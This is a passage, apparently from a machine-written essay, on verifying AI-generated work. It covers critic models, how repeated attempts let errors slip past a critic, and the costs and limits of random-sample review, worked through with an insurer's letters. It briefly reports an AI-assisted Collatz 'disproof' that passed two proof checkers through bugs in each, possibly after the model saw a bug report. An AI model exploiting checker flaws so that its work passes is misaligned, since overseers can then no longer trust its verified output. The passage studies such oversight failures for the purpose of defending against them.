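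$$1-0.71^5\approx 82\%$$

Five attempts give the writer more chances to get an error past the critic, even though the critic is as good as before. In an extreme case, the Collatz "disproof", an AI-assisted proof passed two checkers because of a bug in each. The bugs were unrelated, which ought to have made a shared failure very unlikely. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A firm can protect itself by recording how many attempts each output took and by using one critic only for the final check, just as test data is kept from a model's developers under Annex 22.

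Critics also raise false alarms, and an expert may have to settle them. This takes less time if the critic has to demonstrate the error. When machine-generated inputs expose a bug in Bun's parsers, Claude submits a change that reproduces and fixes the bug, and people review it. Anyone can rerun a failing test. In a written report, the critic could quote the two sentences that contradict each other, or redo the sum that doesn't add up. If the critic finds nothing, the firm has to rely on the critic's measured detection rate, and measuring that requires experts and planted errors.

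### Checking a random share

Sampling applies to the widest range of work because it requires only that an expert can judge an output. The firm picks finished outputs at random, experts check them, and the firm uses the errors they find to estimate how many errors the rest contain.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to write 12,000 routine letters a month. An expert who costs $60 an hour takes 4 minutes to check one, so each check costs $4. The insurer checks 500 letters at random and finds errors in two, a rate of 0.4%. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the true error rate is about $6.3/n$, or 1.26%.

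| | Check every letter | Check 500 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time per month | 800 hours | 33 hours |
| Cost per month | $48,000 | $2,000 |
| Wrong letters that go out | None, if reviewers miss nothing | About 46, possibly as many as 145 |

Checking the other 11,500 letters would cost $46,000 and catch about 46 errors, or $1,000 per error. If the error rate is at the upper bound, the cost falls to about $320 per error. The insurer should rely on the sample if a wrong letter costs $50 to fix, and check every letter if it costs $5,000. Reviewers miss errors too, as the experiments with planted mistakes showed, so the real rate is probably somewhat above 0.4%.

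A random sample can easily miss a rare kind of letter. If 30 of the 12,000 letters concern flood damage and the tool gets every one wrong, there is a 28% chance that the sample contains none of them. Checking ten letters of each kind would expose the problem, but only if somebody thought to treat flood damage as a separate kind. The drug company whose AI tool underrated one site's deviations found the fault only when it compared sites.

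The insurer would also have to take a new sample after each update to the model and whenever the letters changed. If the error rate rose above the limit, the insurer would have to go back to checking every letter until it found the cause. By then some letters with errors would already have gone out, so sampling suits errors that the insurer can correct after the letter is sent.

Checking a sample also requires a large number of outputs. A firm that designs ten bridges a year would learn almost nothing about its error rate from checking three of them, and the other seven would go unchecked.

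Sampling is unacceptable when a single error could kill someone or send an innocent person to prison, however low the average rate. If the 12,000 letters told patients what dose of a drug to take, 46 wrong ones a month would be a disaster, even if that number had been estimated reliably. A hospital could still avoid having an expert read every word by using a small validated program to compare the dose in each letter with the patient's prescription and hold back any letters that differ. Experts could then sample the letters for tone and clarity, but a pharmacist would still have to check that each prescription was right.
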